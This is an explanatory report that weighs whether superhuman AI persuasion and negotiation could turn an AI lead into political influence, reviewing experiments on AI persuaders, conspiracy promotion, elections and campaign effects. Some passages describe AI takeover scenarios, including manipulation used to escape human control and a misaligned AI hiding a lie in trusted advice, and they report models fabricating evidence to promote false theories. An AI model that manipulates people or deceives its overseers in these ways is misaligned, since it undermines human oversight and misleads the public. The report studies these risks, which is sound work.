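# Superhuman persuasion and negotiation as a fast route from an AI lead to political influence

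## The claim and the ideas needed to judge it

Superhuman persuasion is the ability to change what people believe, want or do through communication alone, better than the best human persuaders can. Technological leads have usually turned into power slowly, through factories, power stations and weapons. A company or state with the most capable AI might need far fewer of these, at least at first, if its systems had this ability. It could use them to win over voters, persuade ministers and legislators, negotiate better terms with other states, or supply the advice on which foreign governments act.

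The claim is that this route is both fast and strong. It holds only if five things are true together:

1. A capability lead (the margin by which one actor's AI outperforms everyone else's, and how long it lasts) gives that actor better persuasion or bargaining than its rivals have.
2. The messages and offers reach the people who matter.
3. Those people then decide differently.
4. The change lasts, and nobody reverses it on finding out who was behind it.
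5. All this happens before physical buildout, meaning the construction of factories, data centres, power supply and weapons, would have brought the same influence.

A chain of likely steps can be unlikely as a whole. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole chain would have about a 33% chance of holding. The first step also requires more than persuasive skill, because persuasive AI gives nobody a lead if every campaign and ministry can rent it.

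### Who has made the claim

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward an early version of the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), which lists social manipulation among six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, says an AI would use it to escape human control, gain support and steer people towards the actions it wanted. Bostrom counted an ability as "super" only if it substantially exceeded the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, so an AI that beats the best human debater falls far short. Bostrom was also describing an AI that takes power itself, whereas the claim examined here concerns a company or state that uses one. The computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned whether greater intelligence would bring correspondingly greater power. Bostrom had compared a supercomputer's relation to humans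 with a human's relation to a mouse, and Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant's relation to a mouse.

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo uses three conquests to argue that a small force with only a modest edge in technology and diplomacy can occasionally take over large parts of the world. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men. By the final assault on the Aztec capital two years later, about 1,000 Spanish troops were fighting beside 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors. Kokotajlo credits much of this to diplomacy, and suggests picturing an AI takeover as a conflict between humans and other humans who have AI advisers.

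One commenter replied that smallpox and other diseases were mostly responsible for the conquests, and pointed out that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity, until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo first conceded that the lesson might apply only in times of chaos, then withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. The best answer to the disease objection is probably the third case, Afonso de Albuquerque's seizure of ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, in which plague played no part. The role of force seems harder to answer, since all three men used cannon, and Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each took an emperor hostage. The cases are good evidence that an outsider can assemble a winning coalition quickly, but they provide little evidence about what talk achieves without force behind it.

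Later the same year, Kokotajlo (2020) addressed persuasion directly in *Persuasion Tools*. He imagines chatbots that argue for whatever their owner wants, and "coaches" that tell a user how to win over a particular person. He predicts gradual progress, improving defences and a moderate overall shift in the balance, but argues that moderate shifts matter, such as a coach that makes requests 30% more likely to succeed.

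The best-known statement about timing came from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. In a post of 25 October 2023, reproduced in Karthik Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". This order matters for the last step of the chain, because if persuasion comes early, influence could come early too. *Risks from AI persuasion*, a post that draws heavily on the ideas of the researcher Carl Shulman, took the danger seriously but disagreed about the order. It proposed a test in which people are told that they are about to talk to an AI that may lie to them, and then talk to it for as long as they like. The AI passes if about half of them come away trusting it above their other sources for the next few days. The post put only a 15% chance on such a system becoming possible at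 least a year before AI that can plan strategically over long periods, and called its own numbers "very made-up".

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, combines several of the routes in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He describes personal AI agents that get to know people over years and shape their opinions, and a "virtual Bismarck" that advises a state on strategy. He thinks it possible that AI surveillance and propaganda alone could be enough to take over countries, without any clear moment when a nuclear threat would be an appropriate response. Even this version relies on surveillance as well as persuasion. The clearest link between persuasion and buildout is in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten commentary on a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Alexander notes that AIs could use persuasion before they had automated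 the economy, including to win support for automating it. He calls superhuman persuasion a weak prediction and says that the scenario changes little without it.

Sceptics can accept that an AI could be superhuman at persuasion and negotiation but still deny that this would quickly bring its holder political influence. Tadepalli argues that experiments are an easy version of the task because participants have agreed to pay attention, which most voters have not. Intelligence also cannot make up for every limit on what an AI can do. As *levels of superpersuasion* observes, a far superhuman chess program allowed only half its pieces will lose to a mediocre player. Ministers have advisers, parties and voters who want other things. In a negotiation, a state that can do well without a deal has little reason to accept a bad one, however well the other side argues. Targets who discover a campaign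 may turn against its sponsor, and rivals will soon have capable AI too. On this view, a capability lead gives its holder somewhat better messages, but the quality of messages rarely decides who governs.

### Persuasion, manipulation and bargaining

Much of the disagreement comes from people using "persuasion" to mean different things. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2010), a review of evidence from outside the laboratory, counts a message as persuasive communication if its sender has at least a potential interest in changing the receiver's behaviour. The review excludes payment and coercion. This report does the same, and uses "persuasion" to mean changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication.

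Suppose a foreign AI company wants a minister to move the country's tax records onto its servers. If the company's AI wins the minister over with an accurate comparison of costs, that is persuasion. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. The company would be manipulating the minister if its AI forged a think-tank report and many letters from constituents. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a similar scheme, in which an AI turns a busy politician against a longtime adviser by hiding one lie in mostly correct advice.

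Bargaining works through the terms on offer. The company might offer to build a data centre in the country if the minister signs, and say it will otherwise take the project to a neighbour. The minister may sign while still thinking the move unwise. The outcome depends mostly on each side's outside option (what it gets if there is no agreement) and its resolve (its willingness to bear losses rather than concede), and skill at argument does not directly change either.

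The lines between persuasion, deception and bargaining are not sharp. Deception usually implies intent, and it is unclear whether an AI system has any. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) discusses definitions that avoid this problem by counting any output that leaves people with false beliefs. Bargaining involves some persuasion, because negotiators act on their beliefs about the other side's resolve, and a good bluff changes those beliefs. Much everyday persuasion is also an unspoken exchange. *levels of superpersuasion* points out that people often go along with those who can give them money, status or companionship, which an AI cannot supply by intelligence alone. A state or company that owns the AI can supply them, which makes the claim more plausible for a rich actor, but some of the resulting influence would then come from wealth and not from the AI.

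The word "superhuman" is similarly unclear unless the task and conditions are named. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports on four experiments in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than expert humans. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, knows of the same experiments but places current AI somewhere between the median human and the median professional. Both judgements can be right, because Linch's definition of persuasion includes mass campaigns, capturing attention, building relationships and founding ideologies, while the experiments tested short text conversations on set topics.

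### Opinions, decisions and institutions

Influence over an opinion changes what people think, or at least what they say in surveys. Influence over a decision changes a vote, a signature or an order. Influence over an institution shapes who makes its decisions, what rules they follow and who advises them, so one success also affects later decisions.

Changing people's minds does not reliably change political outcomes. *Risks from AI persuasion* distinguishes beliefs that strongly inform people's actions from those they profess mainly to show which group they belong to, and suggests that the professed kind is probably easier to change and matters less. The outcome also depends on how close the contest is. Three extra points of support would win a referendum that stood at 49% but not one that stood at 40%.

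Controlling the person in charge does not guarantee control of the institution either. Cortés ruled the Aztec capital for a time through its captive emperor. When the inhabitants rebelled, holding the emperor did not protect the Spaniards, who had to fight their way out of the city with heavy losses. An AI adviser that had won a president's confidence would face a milder version of the same problem with the civil service, the courts and the next president.

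### How researchers measure persuasion

Most experiments compare a group that received a message with a control group that did not, and report the difference in percentage points. If the outcome is an attitude rated from 0 to 100, an effect of five points means that the average rating moved by five. This could happen without anyone changing sides, for example if everyone moved from 30 to 35. If the outcome is a choice, five points means that five more people in every hundred chose the option.

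Neither figure shows how well a message worked on those who could still be won over. Many people in the treated group may never have received it, and others agreed already. DellaVigna and Gentzkow therefore compare studies by the persuasion rate, the share of people who did not already agree and whom the message changed:

f = (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

Here y is the share of a group choosing the outcome, e is the share who received the message, and y0 is the share who would have chosen the outcome with no message. T and C denote the treated and control groups. In a simple model, the message persuades a fraction f of the people who receive it and did not already agree, so in each group y = y0 + e × f × (1 − y0). Subtracting the control group's equation from the treated group's and solving for f, the persuasion rate, gives the formula.

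Suppose 40% of people support a policy without any message. A campaign reaches half the people in one area and nobody in a comparable area, and support ends 3 percentage points higher in the first area. Then f = 0.03/0.5 × 1/0.6 = 0.10, or 10%. Out of every 100 people in the first area, 60 did not already support the policy, 30 of those received the message, and 3 of the 30 changed their minds.

To reach the 50% needed to win, the campaign would have had to persuade 10 of the 30 people it reached, or 33%. If it had reached all 60, it would have needed to persuade only about 17% of them. Doubling the audience halves the persuasion rate needed, so an actor with excellent arguments and a small audience may do worse than one with ordinary arguments and a television network.

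A small effect can also reflect a high persuasion rate. In an example from DellaVigna and Gentzkow, letters urging people to vote raise turnout by one percentage point. If only 10% of the group received a letter, and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 50%. Real rates tend to be lower. When canvassers went door to door in New Haven in 1998, they reached 27.9% of their targets. Turnout was 47.2% in the treated group and 44.8% in the control group, which gives a rate of 15.6%. The rate for postcards in the same election was about 1%. This is a lower bound because the calculation assumes that everyone read the cards, and nobody knew how many people did.

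DellaVigna and Gentzkow treat the persuasion rate as an average that varies with the message, the sender's incentives and the audience's prior beliefs, so a rate from one campaign cannot be assumed to hold for the next. Their derivation also assumes that people receive messages at random, but people largely choose what they watch and read. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* finds that their measure often overstates the true causal rate, which is the probability that a person who would not have acted without the message acts after receiving it.

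The formula also leaves out time. Durability, the part of an effect that remains after weeks or months, needs a second measurement, and the interval varies widely between studies. The New Haven canvassers tried to influence what people did within a few days. DellaVigna and Gentzkow also list research on the arrival of Fox News on American cable systems, which covers exposure of up to four years.

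## How far AI changes minds in conversation

Researchers have tested one part of the claim far more closely than the rest, which is whether an AI system can change a willing participant's mind in a typed conversation more than a skilled human could. Models available up to early 2025 mostly could not. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared language models directly with human persuaders. AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a 0–100 attitude scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, that is a difference of half a point, and the top of the interval is a little over two points. An older meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, summarised in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*,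 covered 121 experiments and also found AI and humans about equally effective at changing attitudes and behaviour.

This evidence does not establish parity between AI and human persuaders as a general rule. Hölbling and colleagues ended their search on 22 May 2025, and the models they cover run from GPT-3 to Claude Sonnet 3.7. Seven of their twelve comparisons used a single written message with no conversation. Results differed between studies by much more than chance would explain. Conversation seemed to favour AI once the analysis accounted for the model and the topic, but Hölbling and colleagues acknowledge that twelve estimates are too few for an analysis with that many factors.

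### AI against expert persuaders

The evidence changed with *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports the four experiments that Clark and Linch interpret so differently. Between October 2025 and May 2026, the researchers collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people recruited online, having registered their analysis plans in advance. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a stance on UK policy from 0 to 100. Software then paired them at random with a human persuader, an AI persuader or, as a control, a chatbot that discussed something non-political. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. They chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes, then rated the stance again. The AI persuaders were commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to rely on facts and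 evidence.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested five classes of human persuaders and gave most of them good reasons to try hard. The bonus per conversation was £15 multiplied by the persuader's effectiveness relative to AI, so anyone who matched the AI would have earned the full £15.

| Human persuaders | Pay and prizes | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
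| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour; £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | £24 an hour; about £8 per conversation; prizes up to £1,000 | Four days' notice; 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour; prizes up to £1,000 | Seven days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour; about £8.50 per conversation; prizes up to £1,000 | Three weeks' notice; 8 hours of paid research; about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
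| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | As before, but about £10 per conversation | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters' gap is measured against the AI in their own experiment, and the other gaps against all the AI conversations pooled.

The selected laypeople were the top performers among 1,154 online workers in a four-round persuasion tournament. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policy stances by vote. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Averages could hide individuals who were more persuasive than AI, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each persuader in the first two experiments. The best human's estimated effect was 9.9 points, against 13.9 for AI. Of the people who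 initially opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the class of persuader.

This lead over experts covers only typed conversations about policy between strangers, and some of the rules made the task harder for humans. The platform disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, but a real campaign worker would have prepared answers ready to paste. Human persuaders also could not type while they waited for a reply, and the canvassers lost whatever their voices and faces contribute on a doorstep.

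### Speed, length and the number of claims

Two further arms of the study tested ways to close the gap. In the first, the 43 debaters who returned were coached. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They then wrote longer messages with about 50% more claims, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. Compared with the AI in the same experiment, they went from 6.0 points behind to 4.1.

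In the second arm, Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace. Debaters had averaged 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds over each one, whereas the AI had averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). It argued about as well as some of the best debaters in the world, which suggests that its superhuman advantage lay in how much it could write.

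Hackenburg and colleagues' explanation for this is that AI persuades mainly by making more checkable factual claims in a conversation than a person can. The limits on length and speed cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learnt each fell by nearly 12 points, about twice as much as their ratings of how well understood they felt. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

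An earlier and larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had similar findings. It had 19 models argue for stances on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 British adults. The models were given eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling, moral reframing (recasting an argument in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening. The instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, at 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be persuasive. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the bare instruction. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

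This explanation has gaps. Nobody has varied only the number of claims, and slowing the AI down also made the conversation less enjoyable. Additional claims must also have diminishing returns. At 0.3 points per claim, losing 25 claims should have reduced the AI's effect by about 7.5 points, but it fell by 4.2. The debaters' result is harder to explain. The reported increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%, implies that they made fewer than five claims per conversation even after coaching, yet they tied with a slowed AI that made about 12. If claims explained everything, that AI should have won by a few points. Either the debaters offered something that a count of claims misses, or the long pauses made the AI less persuasive in some other way.

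It is also unclear why more claims would help. Hackenburg and colleagues list three possibilities that their data cannot distinguish: each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that works on a given person, or people may take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. Which explanation is right affects how far the method could go. If it is the second, an AI that could guess the winning argument could make that one claim instead of 37.

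### What a better model adds

For an AI lead to turn into political influence, better models must first be more persuasive by enough to matter. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are the best evidence on this because they separately varied the factors that might affect persuasiveness.

Larger models were modestly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of 1.6 points, from a base of 10.6 points for the leading models of the time. Among the commercial models alone, the relationship was too noisy to detect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), both probably much larger.

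Post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after it has learnt from its main body of text, could matter more than computing power. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, more than the projected gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Hackenburg and colleagues also tried training models specifically to persuade. Fine-tuning them on some 9,000 highly persuasive conversations did almost nothing. A second method used a reward model, a separate system trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points to open models, which started at 7.3, but only 0.6 to commercial models, which started at 9.8.

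Personalisation, a common public worry about AI persuasion, added 0.4 points to a base of 8.5. The models had people's initial attitudes and their reasons for them, and in some versions their age, gender and party. None of the personalisation methods added more than one point. This does not settle how much personalisation would add for an assistant like the one Amodei describes, which would know its user for years, because a short questionnaire reveals much less about a person.

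Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that setting every factor to its most persuasive value would produce an effect of 15.9 points on average and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. The corresponding effects in the average condition were 9.4 and 15.2 points.

These results are mixed for an actor hoping to profit from a capability lead. A rival with a tenth of the computing power would trail by less than two points and could cheaply recover some of that. In the preprint of the same study, Hackenburg and colleagues report that the reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Records of which conversations changed people's minds may be scarcer than computing power, and a company with hundreds of millions of users is well placed to collect them. The UK AI Security Institute, the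 government body behind much of this research, withholds most of the transcripts from the expert study, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

In the British experiments, conversation was about three points more persuasive than a single 200-word message. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive nor customised messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British experiments probably deserve more weight because their sample was far larger and could detect smaller differences.

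### True and false claims

Accuracy may suffer if models persuade through volume, and in the 2025 experiments most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Overall, fact-checking rated 81% of claims as accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate.

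The falsehoods do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate evidence, its claims became slightly less accurate and no more convincing. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the senior researchers on the project, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A likelier explanation for the falsehoods is that a model told to produce more facts runs short of good ones.

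AI also appears to be about as good at promoting false claims as at debunking them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and had an AI argue for or against it. Fact-checking later classified about nine in ten of these theories as false. With a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 0–100 scale when the AI promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 when the AI debunked it. The ordinary version, with its safeguards, promoted the theories just as readily and raised belief by 11.9 points. Very large changes of mind were more common after debunking, however. With the version without safeguards, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points after debunking, compared with 7% after promotion.

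With one added instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments, promotion raised belief by only 4.6 points, while debunking still lowered it by 11.0. Promotion weakened partly because the AI failed to make the case at all in about 15% of these conversations, often arguing against the theory instead. Even when it did make the case, the truthful version had only 64% of the ordinary model's effect. The remaining effect probably came from true facts arranged to mislead, which fact-checkers would struggle to flag.

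Costello and colleagues then tested four newer models and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories it was told to promote by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories instead, and belief fell by 14.0 points. A developer can evidently build a model that resists this use, but that gives little protection against an actor who owns the model and sets its safeguards.

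Two other findings are more reassuring. In the first experiment, a follow-up conversation that corrected the AI's false claims lowered belief to about six points below its starting level. However, participants got the correction immediately, along with an admission that the AI had misled them, which a real campaign would be unlikely to make. People were also more careful in public than in private, which may limit how much converts spread a manipulator's message. The share who said they would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after debunking but rose by at most nine after promotion, and the rise was not statistically reliable for any model.

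### Votes in three national elections

Most people know little about most of the policies in these experiments. Candidates for national office are a harder test. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran this test before three elections. In each country, they randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

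Before the 2024 US presidential election, the effects were small. An AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale of candidate preference. Accounts differ on how far an AI arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters towards him. Gabriela Czarnek, one of the researchers, told Science in Poland it was 2.3 points, while 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* gives 1.51. On stated vote choice, support for Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher among people who had talked to the pro-Harris AI than among those who had talked to the pro-Trump one. The corresponding difference for Trump was 2.2 points.

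The Canadian experiment ran in the week before the April 2025 federal election, with 1,530 participants. The same comparison gave 8.4 percentage points for the Liberal leader Mark Carney (confidence interval 5.1 to 11.8) and 9.8 for the Conservative Pierre Poilievre (6.7 to 12.9). In Poland, with 2,118 participants before the 2025 presidential election, it gave 9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski (4.5 to 14.4) and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki (2.2 to 10.3).

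Rand told the news agency AFP that roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland had switched their vote, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). Everyone in these experiments talked to a persuasive AI, so the differences above compare voters who talked to one side's AI with voters who talked to the other's. When Lin and colleagues compared people's answers before and after the conversation, the gains in Canada were 5.0 percentage points for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre, and in the United States 2.1 for Harris and 1.4 for Trump. These gains are closer to what a campaign would get if it alone had such a system. If both sides had one and reached the same voters, much of the gain would probably cancel out.

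The American conversations also affected whether people said they would vote. Supporters became about 2.5 points more likely to say they would after talking to an AI that argued for their candidate, but not noticeably less likely after talking to one that argued for the other candidate.

The election experiments only partly support the information-volume account. In Canada, telling some of the AIs to avoid facts and evidence cut their before-and-after gain for Poilievre from 7.2 points to 2.5, but made no reliable difference for Carney. In Poland, no strategy differed reliably from the others in its effect on vote choice. Each group had a few hundred people, so the experiments could easily have missed a moderate difference.

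### From opinions to actions

Changing an opinion rating takes no effort, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. A conversation with an AI, usually under ten minutes, raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

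Across conditions, the size of the effect on attitudes did not predict the size of the effect on petition signing. In the second experiment, instructing the model to supply information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies at raising support for the petition but the worst at getting people to sign it, raising the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points. A combined strategy that let the model choose among all the others raised it by 23.7 points. Opinion changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while most signatures came from people who already did.

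There are reasons not to make too much of this. Sixteen points is still a large effect, and in the first experiment the information prompt did about as well as the others. The correlations also rest on only 15 conditions in one experiment and 8 in the other, and the eight strategies differed by at most 7.5 points on signing, which left little variation to predict. But the results do undermine attempts to infer political action from an attitude scale. They also widen the range of uses for AI persuasion, since an actor could gain a good deal from AI that rouses existing sympathisers, even if it converts nobody.

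AI also outperformed human professionals at raising money. In the fourth experiment of the expert study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. They increased donations by 6.6 pence per person over the control group, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. The AI was again instructed to give information, but this time about what a single donation achieves rather than the issue in general. The sum was tiny, and participants had only just received it. It is unknown how well AI would do at securing a standing monthly donation or a vote.

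### How much remains after months

All the effects described so far were measured within minutes of the conversation, and they fade with time. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36–42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after one month. Petrova (2025) reports in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* that about a third of the American effect in the election experiments lasted more than a month.

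The longest follow-up comes from the expert study. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, 2,782 participants in the first three experiments rated the same policies again. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger. In the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much of it they gave away.

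Even a small surviving effect is evidence that people were not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. AI kept 14% of its effect and humans kept 5%, which is evidence against the idea that long, rapid messages win only shallow agreement that fades sooner. But a campaign that talked to each voter once, in the spring, would have little effect left by the autumn. It would have to reach people shortly before they vote or keep talking to them, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations increase the effect or only restore what has faded.

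## What election campaigns show about the limits of mass persuasion

Human campaigns persuade least just before people vote, which is when a persuasive effect that fades within months would matter most. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, brought together 49 field experiments on American campaigns, 40 by earlier researchers and nine of their own. From the earlier studies, their best guess is that a visit, call, letter or advertisement in the last two months of a general election wins over about one voter in 800. They think those studies could support a figure of one in 175 at most.

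Their own experiments tested door-to-door canvassing, the method that seemed most likely to work. Working America, a national canvassing organisation, first enrolled voters in online surveys on many subjects. Its canvassers then gave some of the people who answered the door a persuasive script and others an unrelated one, and later surveys compared the two groups. Everyone in the comparison had spoken to a canvasser, so undelivered messages cannot explain the results. Across these and earlier studies of late personal contact, the average effect was 0.58 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.50 to 1.66. This range excludes large effects, but it includes effects of 1.5 points, which would decide many close races.

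Kalla and Broockman attribute the small effects to the information voters already have. In a general election, every candidate has a party label, which settles the choice for most people. By the last weeks, voters have also learned from news coverage nearly everything about the candidates that they care to remember. If this is right, persuasion should work better in contests without party labels or very early in a campaign.

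### Where campaigns do persuade

Campaigns had clear effects in primaries, where all the candidates belong to one party, and in votes on ballot measures, so persuasion worked better there than in general elections. Six weeks before Philadelphia's Democratic mayoral primary in 2015, Working America's canvassers raised support for their candidate by about 11 percentage points, measured a week after the visit. In the last week of the campaign, the estimated effect was still 9 points, but it was too imprecise to rule out zero.

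Early contact in general elections also worked, but only briefly. In late August 2016, the same organisation raised support for the Democratic candidate in Ohio's Senate race by about 6 points. By election day the gain had disappeared among the voters who had shown it, and canvassing in the final weeks had no detectable effect on that race. In 2006, television advertisements for Rick Perry, the governor of Texas, raised his support by about 5 points many months before the election, but that gain was gone within a week or two.

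A few campaigns did change votes late in a general election, mostly by finding people who had a reason to switch sides but did not know it. Before the 2008 Senate election in Oregon, a pro-choice group surveyed voters and wrote only to those who shared its position. Many had not realised that the Republican senator did not consistently support abortion rights. The letters moved their votes by 3.9 points. Few campaigns could copy this, because most voters do not answer surveys and few candidates disagree so much with their own supporters.

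The best-known case of lasting persuasion by human canvassers comes from outside candidate elections. In a 2016 field experiment, Broockman and Kalla found that one deep canvassing conversation could reduce prejudice against transgender people for months. Deep canvassing relies on sympathetic listening, and it later did poorly when AI systems tried it. But the voters in the 2016 experiment had no party's candidate to defend, and the experiment does not show that the method would change a vote for president.

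### How much better the best advertisement is

Persuasion is easier in an advertising experiment than in a real campaign, because participants watch the advertisement and answer questions straight afterwards. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 such experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign. According to the corrected figures in *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), Science Advances 6(36)*, the average advertisement moved opinions of a candidate by 0.056 points on a five-point scale. It moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. Inattention does not explain these small effects, because 91–96% of those shown a campaign advertisement remembered seeing one when the researchers checked.

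Published experiments may overstate effects if researchers don't publish their failures. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by analysing every test of a candidate advertisement that the technology company Swayable ran for its clients in 2018 and 2020. These 146 experiments tested 617 advertisements, all from Democratic or left-leaning campaigns, on more than 500,000 respondents. Each respondent watched either an advertisement or an unrelated public service video, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to vote for a candidate. The average advertisement moved this rating by 2.3 points in 2018, 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race.

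Some advertisements were clearly better than others. One that was a standard deviation above average was about 51% more persuasive. In the presidential race, the mean effect was 0.85 points and the standard deviation was 0.34. If effects follow a bell curve, the best of 100 such advertisements would move people by about 1.7 points, which is twice the average but still small.

Finding the best advertisement is difficult. Hewitt and colleagues had assistants code the advertisements for tone, messenger, emotion, use of facts and many other features that theorists and consultants consider important. Almost none of these features predicted success consistently from one election to the next. The one partial exception was "pushiness", which was associated with better opinions of the candidate in both sets of 2020 races but did not reliably predict voting intentions.

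Campaigns therefore gain from testing their advertisements, and rich campaigns gain most. Hewitt and colleagues simulated a Senate campaign that pays $200 in advertising per vote, $15,000 to make each advertisement and $2.50 per test participant. With $5 million to spend, the campaign would win 25,000 votes without testing and about 15,000 more with it. With $1 million, testing would add only about 1,600 votes to 5,000. These figures assume that an advertisement that beats the others in a survey beats them by the same proportion on television, which nobody has properly checked. If that assumption holds, an AI that could write and screen thousands of advertisements cheaply would give its owner a real advantage, though only by increasing an effect that is small to begin with.

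### When one side advertises more

American television stations broadcast to fixed groups of counties, so similar neighbouring counties in the same state can see very different numbers of political advertisements. This creates a natural test of one-sided persuasion. *Political Advertising and Election Results* (Spenkuch and Toniatti, 2018) compared such neighbours in the 2004, 2008 and 2012 presidential elections. Where the average resident saw about 22 more advertisements for one candidate than for the other, that candidate's margin was about half a percentage point larger.

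In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) extended the comparison to more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018. They estimated how much a candidate's share of the two-party vote changes with an advantage of 100 airings, and with an extreme swing from three standard deviations below the average balance of advertising to three above it. In a presidential race, that swing is about 2,800 airings over two months.

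| Office | Gain from 100 more airings (points) | Gain from an extreme swing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| President | 0.02–0.03 | 0.5 |
| Senate | 0.04–0.06 | 1.0 |
| Governor | 0.06–0.09 | 1.35 |
| House of Representatives | 0.08–0.09 | 0.9 |
| State attorney general | 0.19–0.26 | 1.6 |
| State treasurer | 0.34–0.35 | 1.5 |

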